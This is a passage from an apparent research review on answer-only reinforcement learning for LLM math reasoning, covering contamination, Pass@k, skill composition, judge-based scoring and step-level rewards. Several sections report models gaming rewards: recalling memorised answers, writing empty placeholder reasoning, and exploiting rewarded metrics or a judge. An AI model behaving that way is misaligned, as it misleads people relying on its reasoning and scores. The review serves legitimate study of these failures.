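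The classifier never responded on AIME 2025 or LiveMathBench, so the model's accuracy could not change. This shows that the classifier is selective, but it does not show that the neurons are irrelevant to ordinary reasoning. In a separate experiment without the classifier, increasing or reducing the activity of selected neurons had no systematic effect on uncontaminated problems. On contaminated problems, it changed accuracy by about four points in either direction at layer 18. The researchers had chosen these neurons partly because the neurons promoted tokens of the correct answer, so suppressing them could also lower accuracy when the model had worked the answer out rather than remembered it.

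### Gains without remembered questions

Later experiments suggest that random rewards can also help for reasons other than contamination. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) argues that their effect depends on whether the model is already good at the kind of task, whether or not it has seen the test. Chen and colleagues report gains from random rewards for a version of Llama-3.1-8B previously trained on solutions by DeepSeek-R1. In one run without clipping, its MATH-500 accuracy rose from 65.6% to 76.6% within 100 steps, but then training became unstable and accuracy fell sharply.

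This does not rule out contamination, because Chen and colleagues report signs of it on MATH-500 in both the original Llama model and DeepSeek-R1. They attribute the gains to the model's strength, since a stronger model writes fewer wrong solutions that a random reward could reinforce. That may be why random rewards harm strong models less, but it doesn't explain why those models improve, because their formulas still give right solutions an average advantage of zero.

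Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, provide better evidence by using newly generated word problems. They trained versions of OLMo-2-7B saved at different points in its pretraining. One version, saved early in a late phase that used more task-focused data, initially solved 13.5% of the problems. Eight runs with random rewards raised this by 26.8 points on average, and four of them ended between 59.0% and 77.5%. But the effect was erratic across twelve versions from that phase, with average changes ranging from −11.8 to +26.8 points and exceeding 10 points for only three versions.

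In another experiment, Mao and colleagues replaced the training questions with random tokens but kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem and show the reasoning. The best of 32 runs rose from 20.5% to 68.5% on real problems. Without the instruction, no run got above 23%. Random tokens and random rewards can't teach arithmetic, so the model must already have had much of the skill without using it reliably. Mao and colleagues acknowledge that the model may only have learned a better way of producing its answers.

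These results make random rewards an imperfect test for contamination. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports that random rewards did not improve any of the model's benchmark scores, and takes this as evidence that the test questions had been removed from the training data. That is reasonable support, but a gain would not have proved contamination. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on faulty rewards, considers the cause of the Qwen gains an open question because the competing studies differ in their prompts, clipping and models.

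### When a correct reward would favour recall

The Qwen experiments show that reinforcement can strengthen recall when the model can already retrieve the answer. The theorem of Wen and colleagues implies that rewarding correct final answers could do the same on remembered problems, if recalling the answer succeeds more often than deriving it. On a new problem the model has no answer to retrieve, so the same reward would favour derivation.

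Yan and colleagues did not test this prediction. They located the retrieval mechanism in models trained with spurious rewards, using problems they considered contaminated, so their results do not show that correct rewards on new problems produce the same mechanism. The steady improvement on random arithmetic under correct rewards cannot come from remembered answers. In Shao and colleagues' experiments, correct rewards also affected the coding habit differently. The model used code more often at first, then less often as it got better at solving problems in words.

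Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, examined 13 saved versions of OLMo-2-1B from ordinary answer-only training, during which its accuracy on GSM8K rose from 58.0% to 61.3%. A simple classifier could tell early versions from late ones by their activations at the final answer, but barely by those at the reasoning steps. Other classifiers detected planted arithmetic errors about equally well in all 13 versions. Training seems to have changed mainly how the model produced its final answer, which is compatible with recall but also with writing down a derived result more reliably. The model is small, and its accuracy rose by only 3.3 points.

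Developers who want to rule out recall should test for contamination before reinforcement learning, because the training can make contamination harder to detect. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) describes an experiment on a three-billion-parameter model deliberately trained on test problems. At first, a standard detection method scored 91.49% at distinguishing seen from unseen problems, where guessing would score 50%. After 280 steps of reinforcement learning, the method did little better than guessing, while the model's benchmark scores had risen.

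## Choosing an approach and carrying it out: what answer-only training improves

A model can also gain accuracy by becoming more reliable at methods it already had. In April 2025, Yue, Chen and colleagues argued in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that this is most of what answer-only training does. They sampled up to 1,024 solutions per problem from models before and after this training. The trained models did better on a single try, but with tens or hundreds of tries the original models caught up and usually overtook them.

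Their most detailed figures are for Qwen2.5-7B, which they trained with GRPO on 2,000 competition problems from Omni-MATH. They tested it on 821 other Omni-MATH problems and on MATH-500.

| Training steps | Training problems, Pass@1 | Training problems, Pass@256 | New Omni-MATH problems, Pass@1 | New Omni-MATH problems, Pass@256 | MATH-500, Pass@1 | MATH-500, Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
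| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% | 34.5% | 96.2% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% | 74.4% | 97.2% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% | 75.4% | 96.0% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% | 76.3% | 95.4% |

By step 150, the model had made most of its gains on new problems and had lost almost no coverage (the share of problems it can solve in many tries). Over the next 300 steps, as the model fit the same 2,000 training problems more closely, Pass@1 rose by another 16.4 points on those problems but only 3.2 on the new Omni-MATH problems. Coverage of the new problems, measured by Pass@256, fell by 4.4 points over those steps, which was most of its total loss of 5.2.

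Yue and colleagues also checked that the rare solutions were not just lucky guesses. They read the correct-answer solutions to GSM8K problems that a model solved less than 5% of the time. The untrained model had at least one soundly reasoned solution to 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model to 23 of 25. (Wen and colleagues dispute the broader comparison by rescoring Pass@k to count only sound solutions.)

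The paper has less evidence for its stronger claim, that all the reasoning of the trained models already exists in the untrained ones. The untrained model assigned high probability to the trained model's solutions, but the researchers measured this on only two problems.

### Planning and execution

Pass@k does not show which part of problem solving improved. Qin, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Decomposing Elements of Problem Solving*, divided it into planning (finding the steps that solve a problem), execution (carrying them out correctly) and verification (noticing and fixing errors), and measured the first two.

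Planning is the part closest to choosing a concept. In the roots problem, deciding to use Vieta's formulas is part of the plan. The solution that begins with r + s = −6 has a valid plan but executes it incorrectly.

Qin and colleagues used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-Instruct models with 0.5, 1.5 and 7 billion parameters on the MATH training set, then sampled 64 solutions to each MATH-500 problem. They used another language model, GPT-4.1-mini, to list the key steps in each reference solution, leaving out the calculations, and to check whether each sampled solution included all of them. If a solution did, GPT-4.1-mini also checked it for mathematical or logical errors that led to a wrong answer. The plan grade is the share of solutions with every key step, and the execution grade is the share of those solutions that carry out the steps correctly.

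Even the smallest model found a valid plan for most problems. Larger models were much better at execution, and GRPO also mainly improved execution. The paper concludes that GRPO does not improve planning, but its results section reports an effect on planning that is smaller than the effect on execution.

The model made fewer elementary errors, such as contradictions or claims on the level of a triangle having six sides, but not meaningfully fewer errors about high-school mathematics. This supports the critics' view, since the model became more careful without seeming to learn more mathematics.

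For the 1.5-billion-parameter model, Qin and colleagues also compared accuracy on each problem before and after training. On the training set, accuracy rose most, by 45 points, on problems the model had previously solved about 40% of the time. On the test set, it rose most, by about 35 points, on problems the model had previously solved about 60% of the time, where a majority vote would already have found the answer. Of the problems the model had not solved before training, it solved two in the training set and none in the test set afterward. Qin and colleagues call this limit a "coverage wall".

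This pattern follows from how GRPO works, because a group of answers gives a training signal only if some are right and some are wrong. A problem that the model solves 40% of the time produces such a mixture in about 98% of groups of eight, and a problem it never solves produces none. However, 64 failed tries don't show that a model can't solve a problem, since a model that succeeds once in a thousand tries has only a 6% chance of solving it in 64.

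### Why MATH-500 is a weak test of planning

Even the 0.5-billion-parameter model usually found a valid plan, so training had little room to improve planning. Qin and colleagues suspect that planning is much harder on advanced competition problems.

They also note that most MATH-500 problems have essentially one approach, with three or four steps. This makes plans easier to grade, but the type of problem often indicates the method, so a model could get a good plan grade by reusing a familiar pattern. It might even have memorized the plan, since a related model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, had probably seen many of the questions in pretraining.

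The grading may also confuse the two skills. If an early slip keeps a solution from reaching the last key step, the grader may record a planning failure. It may do the same when a valid solution uses a different method from the reference.

### An artificial task with a separate plan

To find out when training can reach new solutions, Qin and colleagues built an artificial task and trained a small model on it from scratch. Each question gives a starting state, and the model must apply a series of actions to it. It must learn from its pretraining data which state each action leads to.

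The question represents the actions indirectly, through a series of symbols. Each change from one symbol to the next stands for an action, according to a second table that the model must also learn. Working out the actions corresponds to planning, and applying them to execution. In pretraining, each action also came with a context token that usually identified it. This clue was unreliable in the later problems, so a model that depended on it would fail, much like one that reuses a template.

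After pretraining, the model solved about 40% of new problems on one try. GRPO made it more reliable, but Pass@128 rose only slightly, as in the experiments on real mathematics. Three changes increased coverage more: removing the misleading clues, reducing the number of possible actions, and using four times as many problems for reinforcement learning. The larger training set helped greatly, though some problems remained unsolved.

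Qin and colleagues conclude that answer-only training can find new solution paths if the model tries new actions and can apply what it learns to problems with a similar structure. They note that their artificial task has few states, so random sampling finds new solutions more easily than it would in mathematics.

### Thirteen versions of one small model

Bangera and Gupta similarly argue, based on the 13 saved versions of OLMo-2-1B, that the model already had the knowledge and that training only helped it use its best solutions first. Single-try accuracy on GSM8K rose by 3.3 points, while Pass@256 rose from 94.5% to 96.9%.

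The rise in Pass@256 amounts to three more problems solved out of 128. The earliest version examined had already had 200 steps of reinforcement learning, so there is no comparison with the model before that training.

Their internal measurements concern error detection rather than planning. Classifiers that use the model's activations to detect planted arithmetic errors scored between 0.80 and 0.84 for all 13 versions, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. In a further test with more data, scores averaged 0.98 at one layer, which leaves almost no room for training to improve them.

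These classifiers measure whether the model detects arithmetic errors, which has little to do with choosing a method. The result is compatible with Qin and colleagues' finding about execution, because a model can make fewer errors without getting better at detecting them. Bangera and Gupta limit their claims to this model and to arithmetic.

### Training on the parts and testing on the whole

If a model already solves 95% of a test's problems in 256 tries, the test has little chance of revealing a new ability. Yuan and colleagues make this objection to the Pass@k evidence in a blog post about their own experiments, which are described below. A better test uses problems that the untrained model can't solve and makes clear which skills the training problems require.

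In *OMEGA*, Sun, Hu and colleagues (2025) generated such problems from 40 templates. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on 1,000 problems at a time and tested it on harder versions, on combinations of two trained skills, and on problems that look familiar but need a new strategy.

Training often, but not always, helped with harder versions of the trained problems. Accuracy on logic puzzles started at 30% and rose by 61 points at the trained difficulty and 53 points on harder puzzles. But on greatest common divisor problems, accuracy at the fifth difficulty level stayed at 3% after training on the first four levels.

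Combining skills was harder for the model. Training on the divisors of integers and on the roots of polynomials did not help it solve problems that combine the two, such as finding the greatest common divisor of two polynomials. Most other combinations improved only slightly, and the largest gain was 15 points.

The tests of new strategies come closest to showing whether a model has learned a concept or a template. In one family, the training problems ask for the roots of polynomials such as −36x³ + 272x² − 412x − 240, which can be found by trying the candidate fractions given by the rational root theorem. One test problem is x⁵ + 10x³ + 20x − 4 = 0. The theorem gives only ±1, ±2 and ±4 as candidates, and none of them works. But substituting x = t − 2/t turns the equation into t¹⁰ − 4t⁵ − 32 = 0, which can be solved as a quadratic in t⁵.

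On most families of this kind, accuracy stayed near zero after training. On one family, about matrix rank, it fell from 70% to 40%, while accuracy on the problem type used in training rose by 56 points. This is good evidence that answer-only training can strengthen a familiar method while weakening a better one.

The earlier theorem would also lead us to expect this result, because the familiar method worked on the training problems. The experiment shows that the model did not invent the new strategy when no training problem required it. It does not show whether the model could learn the strategy from problems that do require it.

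Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, tested whether answer-only training teaches a model to combine skills it already has. They invented functions that transform strings and first taught a model each function separately. Reinforcement learning on single functions made the model better at those but did not teach it to combine them. When the training problems combined two functions, the model learned to combine pairs it had not seen and solved longer chains. The skill transferred to a different task whose basic operations the model already knew. Ordinary next-token training on the same data did not have these effects.

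*Composition-RL* (2026) applies a similar idea to mathematics by linking two problems so that the answer to the first supplies a value for the second. After reinforcement learning on these pairs, a model with 4 billion parameters reached 69.4% accuracy on chains of three problems, compared with 40.3% after reinforcement learning on the original problems. For a model with 30 billion parameters, the figures were 78.4% and 58.5%. But the question specifies how the problems fit together, so the model only has to use each answer in the next problem and doesn't have to choose which concepts to combine.

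In the arithmetic game Countdown, the model must choose how to combine given numbers into an expression that equals a target. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, found that models trained only by reinforcement learning could solve problems with more numbers than those in training and could form expressions with new structures. Some lopsided structures remained difficult.

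### Shortcuts that the starting model almost never found

The strongest evidence that an outcome reward can produce new methods comes from Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe's *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026). They pretrained a small model from scratch on rules for rewriting strings, so they knew everything it had seen and could check every step it wrote. In reinforcement learning, the model had to reduce a string to a single symbol. It received a reward of 1 if the final symbol was right and the steps were properly formatted, even if some rewrites were invalid.

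Each solution is limited to 256 tokens, too few to solve the harder problems by applying one rule at a time. The model can still solve them by merging steps. For example, if the rules allow ae → c and bc → a, it can rewrite bae directly as a.

On the two hardest levels, the pretrained model solved none of 32 problems in 1,024 tries each. After GRPO, the model solved problems at those levels within 16 tries. It first got better at applying single rules, and only later began to merge steps and reuse the merged steps that worked.

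The model could also have learned invalid shortcuts, since the reward did not penalise them. Abdulsalam and colleagues explain why GRPO mostly avoided this. If n of G rollouts are right, and a feature appears in k⁺ of the right ones and k⁻ of the wrong ones, the average push on that feature is proportional to

k⁺/n − k⁻/(G − n)

Suppose two of eight rollouts are right, and an invalid rewrite appears in one of the right ones and four of the six wrong ones. The rewrite's frequency in right rollouts minus its frequency in wrong ones is 1/2 − 4/6, or about −0.17, so GRPO discourages it. The researchers also tried discarding the wrong solutions and imitating the right ones, much as Uesato and colleagues did in 2022. This method copies any invalid rewrite that appears in a right solution, and it led to many more invalid shortcuts.

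In a similar experiment, researchers taught Qwen3-4B to remove one gate at a time from logic circuits, then applied GRPO with a final-answer reward. On four levels of problems too long to solve one gate at a time, the starting model rarely succeeded even in 1,024 tries. After GRPO, the model solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 out of 40 problems in 16 tries, and every success used at least one valid merged step. It also correctly applied X ∨ (Y ⊕ Y) → X, a simplification it had never needed in training, on 7 of 9 circuits.

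This is a counterexample to the view that answer-only training can only make existing solutions more likely. But the new methods compress steps the model could already carry out, and the length limit explains much of the starting model's failure. With a higher limit, that model might have solved some of the same problems one step at a time.

The small model learned to merge steps only if its pretraining data contained sustained runs of reductions. When the data had about as many reductions but they were scattered among other steps, the model did not learn to merge steps reliably.

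### Getting the first right answers

Problems that require a new method help in training only if the model sometimes solves them. In *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026), reinforcement learning alone left accuracy below 3% on chains of four string functions. Supervised training on combinations brought accuracy to about 40%, and reinforcement learning then raised it to about 50%. *Select and Improve* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning extended a model's skill from two-part problems to problems with three to five parts, but only if the earlier supervised training had included two-part examples. This result is in tension, as the paper acknowledges, with that of Yuan and colleagues, whose model learned to combine functions during reinforcement learning.

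Partial credit can also get training started. In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) gave Qwen3-4B-Instruct programming puzzles in a newly invented language. The model solved none of them in 128 tries, and GRPO with a pass-or-fail reward made no progress. They then rewarded the share of test cases that each program passed before switching back to pass or fail. For about 450 steps after the switch, fewer than 1% of programs passed every test, but then the rate suddenly rose to nearly 100%. The temporary reward depended only on how the final program behaved, not on the written reasoning. A mathematics problem with a single numerical answer has no obvious equivalent to the share of tests passed.

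Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, used a teacher model instead. In each of three rounds, they found problems near the limit of what the model could solve in 256 tries, trained it on about 20 teacher-written solutions, and then applied GRPO to problems of suitable difficulty. Across five models, this raised average Pass@256 by 9.8 points over the starting models, while ordinary answer-only training lowered it by 0.5 points.

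The paper reports 538 cases in which a starting model failed a test problem in all 256 tries. After training, 226 of these became solvable, but about 38 that had been solvable no longer were, so the total fell only to 350. The evaluation may also have been unreliable. DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, a model already trained for long reasoning, solved only 15.2% of MATH-500 on one try, while the ordinary Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solved 49.8%. Perhaps the evaluation cut off long solutions, in which case some of the gain could come from shorter or better-formatted answers. The training also used the teacher's solutions, so it was not answer-only.

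### Conditions for learning a new method

The two groups of experiments differ mainly in whether the model could keep earning rewards with its familiar method during training. In OMEGA it could, so it kept using that method. In the experiments by Yuan and colleagues and by Abdulsalam and colleagues, single functions or single steps were not enough, so the outcome reward favoured combining them.

The model also needed the component skills and at least a few early successes. When it never succeeded, researchers had to supply examples or partial credit. More varied training problems may also help, as they did in Qin and colleagues' artificial task.

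Even under these conditions, the new methods were combinations or compressed versions of operations the model had already learned. None of these experiments tested whether a model can learn an unfamiliar mathematical idea, such as the substitution x = t − 2/t, from final answers alone when the training problems require it.

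## Does answer-only training make the written reasoning sounder? Two studies that seem to disagree

Pass@k counts a lucky guess the same as a sound solution. In June 2025, Wen and colleagues at Microsoft Research Asia argued that this is why Yue and colleagues had found that untrained models seem to catch up with trained ones over many tries. When Wen's team counted only solutions with sound reasoning, the trained model stayed ahead on two competition exams. However, in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026), Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues found that on many of their tasks, answer-only training raised accuracy but made the answer depend less on the written reasoning.

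### Counting only sound solutions

Wen and colleagues call their measure CoT-Pass@K, where CoT stands for chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before its answer. It uses the same formula as Pass@k but counts a solution only if both the answer and the reasoning are correct. On the roots problem, two of the eight rollouts had the right answer. Suppose one of those two was the solution with the sign error. Pass@4 is still 79%, but CoT-Pass@4 is 1 − C(7, 4)/C(8, 4), or 50%.

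They compared Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, which other researchers had trained from it using answer-only rewards on about 17,000 problems with whole-number answers. On the 2024 and 2025 AIME, the base model caught up on Pass@K as the number of tries (K) grew, but the trained model kept a clear lead on CoT-Pass@K at every K up to 1,024. That lead was larger on the 2025 exam, which was held after the base model's training data ends.

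The other three tests gave much weaker results. On MATH-500 and AMC23, another set of competition problems, the gap was small because the untrained model could already solve most problems with sound reasoning within a few tries. Wen and colleagues could not tell whether these problems were easy for the model or had appeared in its pretraining data. On Minerva, the trained model was no better than the untrained one. The researchers suspect a mismatch with the training data, since Minerva contains many physics problems and answers that are not whole numbers.

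The effect also seems to depend on the starting model. In the later version of their paper, Wen and colleagues compared a 7-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's solutions with the same model after further answer-only training in mathematics. At large K, their CoT-Pass@K scores showed no distinct gap on either AIME. Perhaps the first model had already learned most of what answer-only training could teach it.

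Guessing is a problem on the AIME because every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. A model that guessed at random 1,024 times would have about a 64% chance of hitting the right answer at least once. Wen and colleagues also print solutions in which the untrained model did more than guess but reasoned badly. In a problem about a rhombus with its corners on a hyperbola, the model wrote that the rhombus must be a square because its diagonals are perpendicular and bisect each other. That conclusion is false, but the algebra that followed gave the correct answer, 480. In a problem about a tetrahedron, the model set up several formulas, some of them wrong, and then announced the right answer, 104, without calculating it.

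### Changes during training

Wen and colleagues repeated the DAPO training to see when the reasoning improved. Their run reached about 44% accuracy on AIME 2024, below the 50% that the original developers reported. For each training problem, they tracked the share of answers that were right and the share of those right answers that had sound reasoning. Both rose from the start, and CoT-Pass@K on AIME 2024 improved noticeably within 20 steps.

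After 400 steps, the model answered most of the training problems correctly almost every time. But on a typical one of these problems, only about 70% of the correct answers came with reasoning the judge approved. The outcome reward could do little to improve the reasoning behind the rest, because GRPO gets no training signal from a group of rollouts whose answers are all correct.

Wen and colleagues also tried to measure the quality of the reasoning without a judge. They took solutions from different stages of training and trained the original Qwen2.5-32B to imitate them. The later the stage, the better the resulting model did on the AIME, and the model trained on solutions from DAPO-Qwen-32B nearly matched DAPO-Qwen-32B's single-try accuracy. Solutions from later stages were generally better training data even when the judge had found errors in them.

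This shows that the solutions became more useful to learn from, but not necessarily sounder. Puduppully and colleagues' experiment with scrambled solutions illustrates the difference.

### How far to trust the judge

The judge, an 8-billion-parameter model called DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, assessed each solution three times. Wen and colleagues report results for three acceptance rules: at least one approval, a majority, or all three. They also checked difficult cases by hand, concentrating on problems where a model reached the right answer a few times but the judge rejected every one of those solutions. This is a good way to find sound solutions that the judge rejected, but it can't reveal flawed ones that the judge approved.

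Taşaltı, Hüdaverdi and Semedo (2026), in *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?*, looked for the second kind of mistake. They took 720 solutions with right answers, written by two newer Qwen models, and made four damaged copies of each. Three judges then assessed every version with essentially the original instructions. The table gives the share that each judge approved by majority.

| Version of the solution | Original 8B judge | Qwen3.6-35B | DeepSeek V4-Flash |
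|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 90% | 98% | 93% |
| One number changed in the middle | 92% | 98% | 93% |
| Last quarter of the reasoning removed | 87% | 92% | 85% |
| Only the final answer changed | 71% | 34% | 18% |
| Final answer changed wherever it appears | 62% | 54% | 25% |

None of the judges reacted to the changed number. The two larger judges rejected most wrong final answers, but accepted more of them when the same wrong number also appeared throughout the reasoning. They seem to have checked mainly whether the reasoning and the answer agreed. CoT-Pass@K never counts a wrong final answer as correct, because a program checks it separately. The errors the judges missed in the middle of the reasoning therefore matter most for this measure.

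The test may be a little harsh, because a single changed digit can look like a typo and nobody checked by hand whether the later steps used it.

Asking the judge several times helps only if its mistakes vary from one attempt to the next. In *The Open Proof Corpus* (2025), the same 8B model graded mathematical proofs with 70.7% accuracy on one try and 71.3% with five votes, while humans reached 90.4%. *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection* (2025) reports that GPT-5, a stronger model, was given 48 proofs that all contained critical errors and approved 7, and that a majority vote of five did not help.

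CoT-Pass@K has another problem, which would appear even if the judge approved answers at random. Suppose an untrained model reaches the right answer to a problem once in 500 tries and a trained model three times in ten. With 1,024 tries, their expected Pass@K is 87% and nearly 100%. If the judge approved one right answer in ten at random, CoT-Pass@K would be 19% for the untrained model and still nearly 100% for the trained one. This gap would come entirely from how often the models are right, though it would look like a large difference in reasoning.

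The actual judge was not random, and many of the untrained model's mistakes were much worse than a changed digit. Taşaltı and colleagues confirm that judges reject many solutions by Qwen2.5 models. Across four of these models, Pass@64 was 20 to 22 points higher than CoT-Pass@64, whichever of four judges they used. One judge approved 62% of the right answers from Qwen2.5 models and 95% of those from newer models. For the newer models, the gap between the two measures averaged only 4.1 points, so CoT-Pass@K adds little to Pass@K for them.

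The best evidence for Wen and colleagues' view is therefore the training run, in which the judge approved a growing share of the solutions with right answers. Getting more answers right would not by itself raise that share. But Wen and colleagues also mention that the model may have learned to write reasoning in which this particular judge finds no errors.

Samineni and colleagues found a similar improvement on GSM8K. After answer-only training, a judge found the steps more coherent, especially on problems the model had newly learned to solve. The researchers treat this as evidence that neighbouring steps fit together better, but warn that it does not show that the whole argument is valid.

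### Whether the answer depends on the reasoning

Yu and colleagues, at Stanford and Schmidt Sciences, did not ask whether the reasoning was correct. Their first measure, causal importance of reasoning (CIR), tests whether the model's answer changes when they cut the reasoning short. They stop the reasoning after each token in turn and calculate how likely the model would be to give its final answer at that point. They then compare this probability with the one after the full reasoning:

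CIR = average over all cut-off points of JS(pₖ, p_T)

Here pₖ is the probability of the answer after the first k tokens, and p_T is its probability after all of them. JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, with each probability treated as a distribution over two outcomes, this answer or any other.

Suppose a model has memorised the answer to the roots problem, 28. It gives 28 a probability of 0.95 before it writes anything and throughout its reasoning, so its CIR is 0. If another model gives 28 a probability of 0.05 for the first two thirds of its reasoning and 0.95 after that, its CIR is about 0.48 with base-2 logarithms.

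The second measure, sufficiency of reasoning (SR), tests whether a reader can get the answer from the reasoning alone. Yu and colleagues delete the answer from the text and ask GPT-4o-mini to follow the reasoning to its conclusion, once with the question and once without it. SR is 1 if the model gives the same answer both times and 0 otherwise. A reader can get 28 from "r + s = 6; rs = 4; 36 − 8" without seeing the question, but "apply Vieta's formulas and simplify" is no use without the equation, so its SR should be 0.

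Neither measure requires the steps to be valid. The solution with r + s = −6 could score well on both.

| Solution to the roots problem | Sound reasoning | Answer depends on it | Reader can recover the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memorised 28, followed by a correct derivation | Yes | No | Yes |
| r + s = −6; rs = 4; 36 − 8, with 28 calculated from these lines | No | Yes | Yes |
| "Apply Vieta's formulas and simplify", followed by a memorised 28 | No, incomplete | No | No |

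### Forty tasks, many of them solvable without reasoning

Yu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B with GRPO on 40 tasks from ReasoningGym, a collection of automatically generated puzzles and exercises. The tasks include rotating a matrix, solving small sudokus and multiplying polynomials. For each task, they used 20,000 training examples, an outcome reward and a limit of 1,024 tokens of reasoning.

CIR fell on 19 of the 40 tasks and SR on 17. At the end of training, CIR was below 0.1 on 18 tasks, so the model had practically settled on its answer before reasoning. On small sudokus, for example, it wrote that it would deduce the missing numbers from the rules, then gave a solution without deducing anything. In the most extreme case, another model, Llama-3.2-3B, reduced its entire reasoning on a number puzzle called futoshiki to "reasoning process here", a placeholder from its instructions.

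To test whether such reasoning contributed anything, Yu and colleagues trained the same model to answer directly, with no written reasoning. On tasks where both measures ended below 0.15, the model that reasoned was on average 5 points less accurate than the one that answered directly. On tasks where at least one measure was high, it was 18 points more accurate. This supports the measures, because they identify fairly well where written reasoning helps.

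Both measures rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy increased by more than 50 points. SR fell on 63% of the tasks with smaller gains. It is unclear whether better reasoning produced the large gains or resulted from them. Model size also seems to matter. For Qwen2.5-7B, SR generally rose during training, though CIR still ended near zero on some tasks.

The result most relevant to mathematics is in an appendix. On the hardest level of the MATH dataset, accuracy rose from 0.11 to 0.56, CIR from 0.23 to 0.51 and SR from 0.23 to 0.42. Accuracy rose by 45 points, so the 50-point mark in the puzzle results is only a rough pattern.

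Yu and colleagues print one solution from before this training and one from after it. The problem asks for the area between y = |x| and y = −|x| + 3. The earlier solution stops after describing the two graphs. The later one works out corner points and calculates the correct area, 4.5. But the region is a square with corners at (0, 0), (1.5, 1.5), (0, 3) and (−1.5, 1.5), and the model described a triangle with corners at (−3, 3), (3, 3) and (1.5, 1.5). The triangle happens to have the same area, so the later solution is a false positive, even though it is more detailed and a reader could follow it to the right answer.

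### Two remedies

Yu and colleagues first tried a little supervised training before GRPO. They chose eight tasks on which both measures had ended near zero and had a stronger model, o3-mini, write worked solutions. They trained Qwen2.5-3B to imitate the reasoning in these solutions, but not the final answers, and then gave it the usual answer-only training.

| Worked solutions used first | CIR at the end | SR at the end |
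|---|---|---|
| 0 | about 0.05 | below 0.1 |
| 2 or 8 | 0.18–0.28 | 0.45–0.5 |
| 64 | about 0.4 | about 0.65 |
| 512 | about 0.4 | about 0.75 |

Accuracy levelled off at about 0.3 without the worked solutions and reached roughly 0.5 to 0.63 with the larger sets of them. Written reasoning could therefore have helped on these tasks. With only an outcome reward, the model found a way to get some answers right without written reasoning and did not learn to use it.

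Their second remedy, which needs no worked solutions, adds CIR or SR to the outcome reward, making it a process reward. Rewarding either measure raised both, while accuracy stayed about the same as with the outcome reward alone. The rise in the unrewarded measure matters because a model can learn to exploit the one it is rewarded for. For example, it can easily raise SR by copying the question into its reasoning. Yu and colleagues therefore repeated the measurement after removing any restatement of the question, and the gains remained.

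These rewards still don't make the reasoning correct. In one puzzle, the model has to find the fewest swaps needed to make a string of 0s and 1s alternate. After training with the CIR reward, it wrote two long lists of unexplained numbers and concluded that the answer was 557.

### Where the two studies agree

The studies disagree less than their titles suggest. Wen and colleagues measured whether the reasoning is sound, and it improved most clearly on competition problems that a model can rarely solve without working them out. Yu and colleagues measured whether the reasoning affects the answer and whether a reader can follow it. These measures fell mostly on puzzles where their model could earn a similar reward by answering directly, and they improved on difficult mathematics.

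Wen and colleagues' theorem suggests that this pattern depends on how often careful reasoning succeeds compared with the alternative. On a hard AIME problem, the alternative is little better than guessing. On a puzzle that the model can answer directly, a full derivation may not help, and each extra step could introduce a mistake. The eight tasks with worked solutions also suggest that the model must already produce useful reasoning occasionally.

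Neither study tested concept use. Wen and colleagues' judge checked for both conceptual errors and faulty calculations, but they do not report how often it found each kind. It would also approve any valid method, regardless of the concept used. Yu and colleagues' measures would not even distinguish using a concept from following a template. For example, a model that squares the middle coefficient and subtracts twice the last one writes 36 − 8 and gets 28. Its answer depends on that line, and any reader can recover the answer from it, but the model may have learned the rule without learning why it works or when it fails.

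## Scoring every step: from human labels to penalties at the first error

Developers can reward valid steps directly, but someone or something has to judge each step. OpenAI published the best-known collection of human judgements for this purpose in May 2023, with *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023). Annotators labelled about 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions to 12,000 MATH problems. They marked a step positive if it was correct and reasonable, negative if it was incorrect or unreasonable, and neutral if the case was unclear. They stopped at the first mistake in each solution.

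The researchers used this collection, PRM800K, to train a process reward model based on GPT-4. Another version of GPT-4 wrote many solutions to each test problem, and the reward model scored each solution by multiplying its estimated probabilities that each step was correct. Three steps at 0.9, for example, gave a score of 0.73. The highest-scoring solution was correct for 78.2% of 500 MATH problems, the set now called MATH-500. On 234 questions from recent exams, picking from 100 solutions this way gave 72.9% accuracy, compared with 63.8% for a reward model trained on final answers and 61.3% for a majority vote.

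These results show that step labels help with choosing among solutions, but not whether they help train a better solver. Lightman and colleagues deliberately left out reinforcement learning, so the model that wrote the solutions never learned from the scores.

The labelling rules let annotators judge the choice of concept a little. They could mark a step neutral if it was technically valid but a poor suggestion, which might include writing out a hundred numbers instead of using inclusion–exclusion. But the labels don't show which concept a step uses, and steps that use different reasonable concepts get the same label.

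### Labels from continuations

Human labels are expensive, so *Math-Shepherd* (2023) replaced the annotators with a program. A language model called the completer continues the solution several times from each step, and the program checks the final answers. A step's soft label is the share of continuations that reach the right answer. Its hard label is 1 if any of them do and 0 otherwise.

Here is how this might work for possible first steps in the roots problem, with eight continuations each. The counts are illustrative.

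| First step | Valid? | Continuations that reach 28 | Soft label | Hard label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| r + s = 6 | yes | 7 | 0.875 | 1 |
| r + s = −6 | no | 6 | 0.75 | 1 |
| The roots are 3 ± √5 | yes | 4 | 0.5 | 1 |
| rs = −4 | no | 0 | 0 | 0 |

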